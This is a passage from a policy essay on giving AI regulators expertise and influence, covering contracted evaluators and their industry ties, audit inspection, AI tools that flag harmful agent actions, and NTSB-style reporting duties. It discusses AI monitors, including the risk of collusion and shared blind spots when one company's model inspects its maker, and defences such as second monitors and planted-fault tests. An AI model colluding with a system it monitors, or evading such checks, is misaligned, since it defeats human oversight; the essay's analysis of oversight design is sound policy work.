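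An agency that develops a technology may also start to promote it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up after concluding that it couldn't do both well. The American AI center already has a mild version of this problem, because its parent department exists to promote economic growth. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to another department for that reason. A regulator could avoid the worst of the conflict by studying how to test and control models without trying to build better ones. But if it relies on companies to lend it their newest models, it will still have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

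### Contracted evaluators

Contractors can start work sooner than new civil servants, and one specialist firm can serve several governments. The European Commission has offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI published its first joint benchmark with the American center, which tests how risky models are in chemistry.

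Scale AI also shows how hard it is to find a contractor with no ties to the industry. It sells training data to AI developers, and in 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of it. Even if the benchmark is excellent, a regulator shouldn't let Scale AI decide whether Meta has passed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that outside assessments of AI still come from firms that AI companies choose themselves. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises a good question about who will audit the AI auditors, although she runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms.

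Hiring outside evaluators can reduce the number of AI experts a government needs, but never to zero, because someone has to check the evaluators' work. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the accounting firms that audit public companies. In 2023, its inspectors found significant deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, even though accounting is a mature profession with detailed standards. The inspectors deliberately look at riskier audits, so the typical audit is probably better. But without any such inspections, a government that hired AI evaluators would not know how often they failed.

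### AI tools for the regulator

A regulator could use AI to read a company's records. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a week, 20 of them harmful, and an AI reader catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag about 1,018 actions, of which 18 are harmful. If an inspector needs five minutes for each, checking them all takes 85 hours, so two inspectors could do it in about a week. Without the tool, they could check about one action in a thousand in the same time and would probably find none of the harmful ones.

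Using AI to flag problems for inspectors is the only remedy that grows as fast as the work it has to check, so regulators will almost certainly need it. But only one flag in 57 is real. Inspectors who dismiss dozens of false alarms in a row may start to dismiss real ones too. They may also lose the skill to judge flags for themselves if the AI always explains them.

The regulator would probably have to get its best tools from the companies it regulates. Using Claude to inspect Anthropic would bring back the risk of shared blind spots and collusion, so Ginns and colleagues would have a second monitor from a different provider approve everything non-routine. That is sensible, but if the provider were OpenAI, it would be supplying a tool that could halt Anthropic's research, and Anthropic would worry about its secrets. The regulator could reduce these risks by running the tool on its own computers,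 testing it with planted faults, and switching suppliers from time to time. It would not need the companies' tools if an open model were good enough.

### Making somebody listen

Pay, research, contractors and AI tools can give a regulator expertise, and a law can give it access. None of these would have helped the American center when presidential advisers decided what to do about Fable. Congress could write the center's duties into law and give its director a fixed term, though the Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal.

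Congress could also copy an arrangement from aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't order the FAA to do anything. It publishes its findings, and the Department of Transportation has 90 days to reply in writing to any recommendation the board sends it, giving reasons if it refuses. A similar rule for AI would cost little. If the center found a serious flaw in a model that a company was using for research, it would publish as much as it safely could, and the secretary of commerce would have to explain in writing any decision to let the work continue.
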